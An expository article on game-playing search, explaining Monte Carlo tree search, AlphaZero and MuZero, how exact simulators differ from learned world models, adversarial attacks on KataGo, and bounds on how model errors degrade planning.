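# Game-playing search, exact simulators and learned world models

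## Game trees, search and the dispute over simulators

In artificial intelligence, search means choosing a move by working out possible continuations before acting. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s. A search program needs a way to find out what each move leads to. In a board game it can use an exact simulator, a program that can restart from any position and return the legal moves, the true next position after any move, and the outcome. Most tasks outside games have no such program. The alternative is a learned model, or world model, which engineers fit to past experience and which predicts the consequences of actions, though its predictions may be wrong.

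AlphaZero (2017), a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using an exact simulator of each game. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) matched it using a learned model instead. Researchers disagree about what these results imply for planning in general, where models are usually imperfect. Understanding the disagreement requires a rough idea of how the search works and where it depends on a simulator.

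### The size of the tree

A game tree has the current position at its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, or node, and each reply branches again, until the branches end at leaves, where the game is won, lost or drawn. Given the whole tree, a player could play perfectly using minimax, which works backwards from the leaves and assumes at every node that the player to move takes the branch that is best for that player. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) illustrates minimax with three possible moves for White and three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

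Shannon also showed why no machine could do this for the whole of chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, a machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years, but the search is infeasible with either figure.) A dictionary listing the right move for every position is also infeasible, because it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries by Shannon's estimate.

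Go's game tree grows faster than that of chess, because a player has about 250 legal moves on average, against 31 to 35 in chess. The Go board has 361 points, and Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo, put the naive tree at 361³⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁶⁷, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview from May 2026. Jang pointed out that this is an overcount, since the board fills up and different orders of play reach the same position, but the tree is still too large for a computer to search in full after such corrections.

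Shannon avoided the problem by looking a few moves ahead and then applying an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without playing on. His example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on, with deductions for weak pawns. According to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, chess programs combined search with evaluation from the earliest days of computer chess to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Shannon wrote that the task was neither to play perfect chess, which was impractical, nor to play merely legal chess, which was "trivial". Playing legally requires only an exact simulator of the rules.

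### States, rewards and values

The programs discussed here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results. Bista (2026) sets out the field's usual notation in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state *s* is the situation at a given moment. An action *a* is a choice open to the program, such as a chess move. A reward *r* is a number the program receives after an action that measures how good the immediate result was. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, often given as a probability for each one.

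The value of a state is the total reward that the program can expect from there onwards under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value = expected total of r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

In chess and Go there is no reward until the end (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and γ is 1, so the value of a position is the expected result. Video games award points during play. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set γ to 0.997 for these games, so a point 100 steps in the future is worth about 0.74 of a point now.

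A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the discount factor, a transition rule and a reward rule. For any state and action, the transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and the reward rule gives the expected reward for that step. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the current state and action, not on how the program got there. A photograph of a chessboard does not meet this restriction, because it does not show whether the king has already moved. Shannon therefore defined a position to include castling rights, the last move (for en passant captures) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

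Planning in a two-player game differs from other planning only in that the opponent also chooses actions and wants the opposite result. Programs handle this by flipping the sign of the value at every other level of the tree. The task is still to find a good policy given the transition and reward rules. An exact simulator supplies both rules. Without one, the program has to estimate them or learn a policy by trial and error without planning.

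### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Plain minimax tries every move down to a fixed depth. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Plaat dates to 2006, instead samples moves, growing a tree one branch at a time and favouring moves that look good or that it has barely explored. Plaat recalls how odd this seemed to researchers used to minimax, since a search that deliberately skips moves can miss a hidden attack. But MCTS worked much better in Go.

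Each pass from the current position down to a new node and back is called a simulation, which is different from a simulator. In AlphaZero and related programs, a neural network makes two estimates about any position. The policy prior indicates which moves are worth considering, and the value function estimates the eventual result. According to the flashcards Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) published with the Jang interview, choosing a Go move with the value function alone would take up to 361 runs of the network, one for each possible next position, whereas a single run of the policy covers all the moves.

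For each move *a* from a node, the program stores the prior P(a), the number of visits so far N(a) and the average value found below it, Q(a). It then follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here N is the total number of visits to all moves from that node. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is larger for moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. Schrittwieser and colleagues use c = 1.25, plus a logarithmic correction that is negligible in a small tree.

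Suppose the program must choose among three legal moves, A, B and C, and has already run four simulations through them. Values range from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

| Move | Prior P | Visits N(a) | Average value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The next simulation begins with selection. The program follows B, which has the highest score, although the network initially rated A highest. The opponent then has two replies, x and y, which the network rates equally at 0.5. An earlier simulation tried x and found a value of 0.75 for the program, hence 0.25 for the opponent. The formula gives x a score of 0.56 and the untried y 0.63, so the program follows y and reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

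The next step is expansion, which requires information about the position after B and y, such as what the board looks like, which moves are legal and whether the game is over. AlphaZero computes this from the rules of the game, while MuZero predicts what it needs with its learned model. Both programs then add the new position to the tree as a node.

The network then evaluates the new node, producing priors for the available moves and a value, say 0.30 for the program. Before neural networks, programs got the value by playing random moves to the end of the game. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 still averaged the network's estimate with the result of a playout, in which a separate policy, much simpler and faster than the main policy network, chose the moves. According to Jang, its successors dropped the playouts and lost nothing.

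Backup carries the new value towards the root. B now has three visits and an average of (2 × 0.60 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.50, down from 0.60 because the search found a strong reply to it. For the next simulation, the scores are 0.87 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.56 for C, so the search selects A. After a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training, the program plays the move with the most visits or, for variety, picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits.

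The numbers at the root are thus averages of the values of positions that the expansion step produced. If the program had computed the wrong position after B and y, the 0.30 would have been the value of a position that could not arise, and the search would still have included it in the average.

### Self-play and Elo ratings

The network has to get its guesses from somewhere. AlphaGo started with the games of human experts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero no human games at all. It began with random settings and played both sides of every game, using MCTS to choose each move. For every position it kept two records: the search probabilities **π**, meaning the share of visits that each move received, and the final result *z*. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

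l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where *v* is the network's predicted result, **p** its policy prior and θ its adjustable parameters. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises a prior that differs from what the search concluded, and the third keeps the parameters small. (The constant *c* here is unrelated to the one in the search formula.)

The search results are therefore the network's training targets. Once the network can predict the result of 800 simulations without running them, the next 800 start from better estimates and search further, which produces better targets. Jang stresses how much information this provides. If two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and the score is 51 to 49 because of one clever move, a program that learns by copying the winner's moves gets one useful example among thousands of useless ones.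 MCTS suggests an improvement for every move, including the moves of lost games.

Search is not guaranteed to improve on the raw policy. If the value function misjudges positions at the bottom of the tree, the backup spreads those errors upwards, and Jang describes cases in which the search then recommends worse moves than the raw policy. Silver and colleagues argue that MCTS tolerates scattered errors fairly well, because it averages many evaluations and the errors tend to cancel. Minimax programs, by contrast, pass the largest single error up to the root.

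AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess over nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate them. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. In a 100-game match against Stockfish after training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Researchers usually report strength in Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score:

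expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, a player's expected score under the Elo system is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent and about 0.91 with a lead of 400 points. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, with the chess engine Komodo, which was rated 3358 in 2016. Komodo's expected score against Carlsen is 0.94 a game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. *MuZero*, an account for general readers by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), says that a gap of 1,000 points in Go is similar to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. Ratings measure strength only relative to other players, and Silver and colleagues caution that the many draws in top-level chess compress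 the scale there.

### The dispute

Branwen's essay is mainly a response to people who think that computational complexity will keep AI weak. The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of most interesting real-world problems grows much faster than their size, so extra intelligence soon helps very little. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, and in the same passage named chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements. Branwen replies that Myhrvold's argument refutes itself, because chess and Go are computationally hard in just the way he has in mind, and machines have beaten people at both.

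On this view, an intractable tree need not stop a very capable AI from planning well. Formal hardness results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, on problems that can grow without limit, and a planner can settle for less. AlphaZero, for example, beat everyone without playing perfectly. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is a textbook example of intractability, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the optimum. Jang makes a similar point about Go, where a network of about ten layers can approximate what he calls a "nearly intractable search problem". He does not say that anyone has solved Go, but he is struck enough by this result to wonder whether the usual account of computational hardness is missing something.

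This seems right but incomplete. Complexity theory studies how much computation it takes to solve a fully specified problem, and the rules of chess fully specify the game. A planner that does not know what its actions will lead to has a different problem, and faster or cleverer search does not obviously help.

That objection appeared within months of AlphaZero's first results. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," he said. His further comments in the article were about goals, although he is often credited with the objection about simulators. He pointed out that a game has a clear score to maximise and a self-driving car does not. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms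 at Berkeley, raised the point about simulators, observing that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can learn the basics in simulation, but simulated physics misses the details of touch, so screwing on a bottle cap still takes practice with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that a true, perfect model is very different from an estimated one, especially when the reality is complex.

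Gregory Stein, a roboticist, made the same case based on how the algorithm works. In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), he noted that AlphaZero knows exactly what the board will look like after each move, which makes growing the tree trivial. The nearest real-world equivalent he could find was predicting the next frames of a video, and systems at the time became inaccurate after a few frames.

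The objection does not separate games neatly from all other tasks. Quanta Magazine mentions protein folding as a real problem with roughly the structure of chess, because chemists know the rules well enough to calculate particular cases but face far too many configurations to try them all. Poker is a game with simple rules, but its players cannot see the whole state. The objection therefore applies to tasks whose dynamics nobody can write down, and is a weak argument against planning when the dynamics are known.

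In their 2019 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind concede that the successful planning programs all relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, and that this prevented their use in robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. Their own program, MuZero, searches much as AlphaZero does, but with a learned model that predicts only rewards, values and promising moves. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, where earlier attempts to plan with learned models had done poorly. In their 2020 account, the researchers explain the limited model by saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops. They suggest that the method may make it possible to tackle "messy" real-world environments whose rules nobody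 knows.

MuZero also addresses a specific complaint from Stein, who had written that AlphaZero must construct explicit future boards and cannot plan wholly in the abstract. A year later, MuZero came close to planning that way, since its internal states don't have to resemble a board.

The rejoinder is that all this only moves the difficulty. Before MuZero existed, Stein had made the general point that planning with an abstract model is often much simpler than creating one. He and his colleagues built a simulated robot that had to reach a distant spot in an unfamiliar university building. It chose among the boundaries between explored and unexplored space instead of planning every step, using a learned estimate of the chance that each boundary led to the goal. Having so few choices made a tree search much like AlphaZero's practical, and the robot stopped wandering into offices that were dead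 ends. But the researchers had designed that abstraction themselves for that task. Stein says it would be useless for washing dishes, and he left open where good abstractions come from.

MuZero's defenders can say that it learned its own model. Critics can answer that it did so in games that run on a computer, where experience is plentiful and a lost game does no harm, and that a robot or a hospital offers no such conditions. The two sides largely agree on what MuZero did, but they disagree about how well its way of learning a model would work where data are scarce and mistakes can do serious harm. Its scores in Go and Atari are only indirect evidence on that question.

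Jang's view does not fit either side well. Asked in 2026 why MCTS had not taken over in language models and robotics, he pointed to the number of possible actions and hardly mentioned bad models. The selection formula compares how often the search has visited each move, but a language model choosing among whole lines of thought will almost never try the same one twice, so the counts are uninformative. Judging a half-finished argument is also much harder than judging a Go position. He expects some form of lookahead to return in these fields, though perhaps not the form AlphaGo used.

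## What an exact simulator gives the search

A program that knows the rules of chess is short and easy to write, but AlphaZero depends on one at nearly every step. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who set out to do without it in MuZero, list three places where AlphaZero uses the rules inside its search tree:

- When the search follows a move, the simulator computes the next position.
- At every node, the simulator lists the legal moves, and the program sets the prior of all other moves to zero.
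- When a line reaches the end of the game, the search stops there and uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

MuZero uses a learned model for all these tasks, except that it still checks which moves are legal in the actual board position.

AlphaZero also uses the rules outside the search tree, for example to score finished training games and to give the network information about castling rights and repeated positions. Silver and colleagues sum this up as "perfect knowledge of the game rules", but the phrase covers several properties that can occur separately. A physics engine can restart from any state, but its predictions are only approximate. Trying a grip with a real robot arm shows what actually happens, but nobody can reset the world to try a different one.

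### What the search would lose

A rules simulator is exact, so the position 40 moves into a line is as reliable as the position after one move. In a Go pattern called a ladder, one side keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. A single stone in the ladder's path can decide whether the group is captured. If the simulator dropped that stone, the search would get the whole sequence wrong. Even with exact rules, the search can fail to look far enough. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which learned Go purely from self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

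The simulator is also fast. In training, AlphaZero ran the 800 simulations of a chess search in 40 milliseconds, or 50 microseconds each, including the network's evaluation. If each simulation took one second, as it might with laboratory equipment, the same search would take over 13 minutes.

Another advantage of a board game is that the position stays the same while the program thinks. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied games without this advantage. In their version of Pac-Man, the game advances by one frame for every 32 simulations, and the program plays quick moves from its raw policy until the search finishes. Longer searches found better moves but took longer to produce them. The researchers trained a small network to decide how long each search should last, and this worked better than using a fixed length.

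Each simulation starts from the current position, so the simulator must be able to return to that position. This lets the program compare two moves from the same starting point. Otherwise, it could try only one continuation. A chess program could instead replay the game from the beginning, but getting back to move 60 takes 60 extra steps. Replaying fails in any task that involves chance, because the same actions may lead to a different state the next time.

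An exact simulator of chess is complete, because the rules apply to every position, including those that nobody has ever played. Almost all positions are unplayed. Plaat puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, and AlphaZero can have examined only a few trillion of them in training. Even ordinary games soon reach new positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected the positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. Only 14.7% of the positions in 1,000 later games were already in the collection, mostly from the opening moves.

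A search has to explore unusual positions to determine why bad moves are bad. Strong players rarely give away a queen for nothing, so a model fitted to their games would have few examples of what happens next. It would be least reliable for the moves that are most important to rule out.

Finally, the simulator gives the search the exact legal moves and final results. AlphaZero's policy for chess has 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving a piece from one square to another, and only about 30 of them are legal in a typical position. Without the list of legal moves, the search could waste simulations on impossible moves or base a plan on one. The results matter even more, because they are the only values in the tree that aren't estimates. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without running the network,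 according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). If the search relied on the network for these positions, it might rate a checkmate as merely a good position and continue past the end of the game.

However, a simulator is exact only for the rules it implements, which may differ slightly from those of the real contest. AlphaZero's training games in chess and shogi ended in a draw if they reached a length limit that its programmers chose. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position, but played its matches under Chinese rules. This difference did no obvious harm, since AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

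### Counting the simulated moves

AlphaZero used its simulator both to play training games and to search before each move in them. Playing the training games requires a simulator that takes little compute and can run a game from start to finish. The search has to return to the same position hundreds of times, and it accounts for nearly all of the simulated moves.

The numbers come from the final account of AlphaZero, published in *Science*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, repeat the preprint's figures for chess, 9 hours of training with 5,000 processors playing the games, and give 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The table below includes the number of training games. (The 2017 preprint had given 21 million games and 34 hours for Go, as Hiroshi Yamashita pointed out on a mailing list for Go programmers.)

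The average length of a game can only be estimated. If each processor ran one search at a time and was never idle, 5,000 processors working for 9 hours at 40 milliseconds a move would play 4.05 billion chess moves, or about 92 per game, counting both players' moves. Each simulation adds at most one new position to the tree, so multiplying the number of moves by 800 gives the approximate number of simulated moves. The table applies the same method to shogi, at 80 milliseconds a move, and Go, at 200.

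| Game | Training games | Estimated moves per game | Simulated moves | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 92 | 3.2 trillion | 103,000 years |
| Shogi | 24 million | 113 | 2.2 trillion | 68,000 years |
| Go | 140 million | 201 | 22 trillion | 712,000 years |

The estimate for chess could be too low by at most a factor of about six, because the published pseudocode stops chess games after 512 moves. A post in *Alphazero news*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, quotes that pseudocode.

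At one second each, the 4.05 billion moves that AlphaZero actually played in its chess games would take 128 years, and the steps in its search would take 103,000 years. With 5,000 machines working in parallel, the games would take a little over nine days and the search about 20 years. So in a task where each step takes a second, an engineer with enough equipment could perhaps collect as much experience as AlphaZero had, but could not search as AlphaZero did. A learned model that replaces the simulator only inside the search, as MuZero's does, removes the need to search in the real environment, but the system must still play the games there.

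### Playing without search

These figures describe training. After training, a program can search before each move or play the move to which its policy network gives the highest probability. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested both options with the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while the raw network, without search, had a rating of 3,055.

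By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points gives the raw network an expected score of about 1 in 200,000. That figure is too small to check by playing games, but search clearly made an enormous difference. The raw network was still a capable player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. That version used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

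AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 without search during play still reflects the search used in training, because the network had spent 40 days learning to predict the moves that search would choose. The comparison therefore measures only what further search adds when choosing a move. How much a network can learn from search depends on the quality of that search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns against saving computing power with very short searches, since these mostly repeat the network's first choice and teach it little.

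In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. This is strong evidence that search doesn't have to be brute force. But AlphaZero still searched thousands of positions every second in those games, all produced by an exact simulator.

Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because Ruoss and colleagues entered the same programs with and without search in one tournament. The policy network alone plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The value network alone scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best result.

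| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Looking one move ahead with exact rules and a good value function accounted for 215 and 126 of those points, respectively. The gains are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, but the experiments aren't directly comparable because AlphaGo Zero could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds and frequent draws compress ratings in chess.

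Ruoss and colleagues also wanted to know how well a network could play without search or self-play training. They had Stockfish 16, a much later version than the one AlphaZero played, evaluate every legal move in the positions from their 10 million games, at 50 milliseconds a move. The 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the best. It still needs the rules to list the legal moves, but it doesn't examine any future positions.

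The largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. In the tournament it was about as strong as Leela's policy alone and far weaker than Leela with search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master-level. They point out that online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play, and that nobody has tested the networks in slow games, where human opponents have time to think.

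This result still depended on a simulator, because Stockfish had searched ahead with exact rules to produce the training data, and the network learned to approximate the results. The strongest of these networks, Leela's Chessformer, learned from the results of Monte Carlo tree search in the same way. The experiments show that a network can store much of what search finds, well enough to play strong moves in positions it has never seen. Some of it is lost, though. Ruoss and colleagues could not completely close the gap to Stockfish, and they suggest that the remedy may be a better design rather than a bigger network.

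Chessformer had learned to imitate a search, which is not quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz and colleagues therefore tried to recover some of the loss by training it further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength hardly changed. In nearly all the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The extra training did not help when the original network had given the right move a probability below about 5%. A version trained only on puzzles became the best at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play.

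### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Chess networks that play without search still learn from a program that searched. Two famous systems from 2019 used no tree search at any stage, although they depended on a game that a computer could run. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each player builds an economy and commands an army. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Schrittwieser and colleagues class both as model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they learned a policy or value function directly from experience instead of planning with a model. At each step, the network took in the current situation and produced an action.

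AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against a league of earlier and rival versions of itself. It ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI Five learned from scratch by self-play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's characters. By then, according to OpenAI, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months.

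Neither program needed to return to a position and try alternatives before choosing a move. Tree search would have been difficult anyway. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that StarCraft offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, which raises the same problem with visit counts that Jang described for language models. Both systems did need a game that could run in thousands of copies at once, faster than real time and with no consequences for losing.

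AlphaZero's search would not work without exact rules, as its critics tend to point out. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not use that search, but they still relied on an enormous amount of simulated experience. Giving up planning is therefore not enough to make these methods work on a task with no simulator. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice would be as hard to obtain in a hospital as AlphaZero's trillions of simulated moves.

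### Exact rules and wrong evaluations

An exact simulator guarantees that the positions in the search tree are correct, but a network estimates their values and can be badly wrong. Attacks on KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods, are the clearest evidence of this.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed, and used a copy of that network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon and lose under Tromp-Taylor scoring. Some Go players dismissed this as a technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing stones. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games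 against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go so poorly that human amateurs can beat it.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until just before its capture, when the ring can no longer be saved. People can learn the attack too. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play.

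KataGo had the correct rules throughout, and a search that examined the right moves would have found the capture. But Monte Carlo tree search runs most of its simulations on lines the network rates highly, and the network's evaluations did not reflect the danger. More search helped surprisingly little. At ten million simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human, the attacker still won about 72% of the games.

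Silver and colleagues' argument that averaging cancels out errors applies only to scattered errors. KataGo's network seems to make the same mistake in every position that contains the ring, so the average is wrong too. A likely reason is that self-play almost never produces such rings, because neither side has a reason to build one. The simulator handles every position correctly, including these, but the value function learned only from positions that came up in training.

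To defend against the attack, KataGo's developers added positions from it to the training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the improved KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

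Go should be one of the easier settings for such a defence, because the rules never change and the simulator can generate as many training examples as the defenders want. But attackers can also use the simulator to generate as many examples as they want, and they need to find only one kind of position that the network still gets wrong.

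## How errors in a model damage a plan

KataGo lost to the ring attack because its network gave wrong values to correct positions. A program that searches with a learned model can also get the positions themselves wrong. The standard result on the effect of such errors is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It applies only to a fixed policy, and limits how far the policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real environment.

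### The simulation lemma

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is the true value of state *s* under the policy, V̂(s) is its value according to the model, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the model's largest error in the expected reward for any one step. ε_T is its largest transition error in any state, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. Half of that sum is the probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a move always leads to X, and the model predicts X with probability 0.99 and Y with probability 0.01, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

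The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A reward error causes a loss of at most ε_R at each of those steps, so the lemma multiplies it by the horizon once. A transition error can do much more damage, because it puts the program in the wrong state and everything predicted from there may be wrong too. A single transition error can lose all the remaining value, which is as large as the horizon, and such an error can happen at any step, so the lemma multiplies by the horizon twice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats reward errors as the milder problem.

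Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most 0.01 and it puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, so ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Reward term | 0.1 | 1 |
| Transition term | 0.9 | 99 |
| Simulation lemma | 1.0 | 100 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound | 0.92 | 50.3 |

The value is within 10% of the maximum with the shorter horizon, but with the longer one the same model could be wrong by the whole range of possible values, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

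Part of the trouble lies in the lemma's proof. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of probability at every step without limit, so after more than 100 steps the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of its size at each step. This gives the bound in the last row:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

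*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that its bound on the value error cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In its example, one state gives the full reward forever. The model gives that state a slightly lower reward and a small chance, at every step, of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. The value error then equals the bound exactly. The paper concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model, since better analysis will not remove the dependence on the horizon.

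The lemma applies to one policy, but a planner chooses the policy that looks best in the model. The model may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of a better one. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the lemma's bound.

### Compounding error

Unlike an exact simulator, a learned model becomes more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a plan as the plan gets longer. If a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of 5 steps right with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. That probability falls to 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.61 for 50. To get all 50 steps right with probability 0.95, the model would need to be right 99.9% of the time at each step.

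This arithmetic often overstates the harm to decisions, because a planner doesn't need every prediction to be right. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the planner picks the best option if the gap between the best and second-best values is more than twice the largest error in its value estimates. If the best move has a true value of 0.70 and the next best 0.50, errors of up to 0.10 in each estimate cannot make the planner prefer the second move.

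Some transition errors do not affect values. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* expresses the difference between true and predicted value as a discounted sum of one-step errors, each of which depends on the difference in value between the predicted and true next states. Confusing two positions of equal value therefore adds nothing to the sum. An overestimate at one step can also offset an underestimate at another. The simulation lemma does not account for this because it is derived under the assumption that every error has the same sign.

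Many planners also carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the real result and plan again, so errors cannot build up from one decision to the next. *HaM-World* (2026), a study of planners for simulated control tasks, estimates that such planners need accurate predictions for only about 3 to 12 steps. In its tests, planning further ahead with the same trained model did not reliably improve results.

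The arithmetic is also too optimistic in other respects. Researchers usually measure a figure like 99% on real states that resemble the training data. After its first mistake, an unrolled model predicts from a state it generated, where it may be much less accurate. A new policy also leads to new states. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *When to Trust Your Model* and found that a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, though more slowly with more training data. MuZero's model has the same problem.

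A model can also have a low average error and still make a rare but decisive mistake, such as leaving out a rule that seldom applies but settles the game when it does.

### How search selects favourable errors

The most serious reason to distrust an average error rate is that a planner searches for its model's best predictions instead of sampling them at random, and a prediction can be among the best because the model is wrong. In this example, a program chooses among four moves using value estimates whose random errors average exactly zero.

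| Move | True value | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.55 | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.45 | +0.17 | 0.62 |

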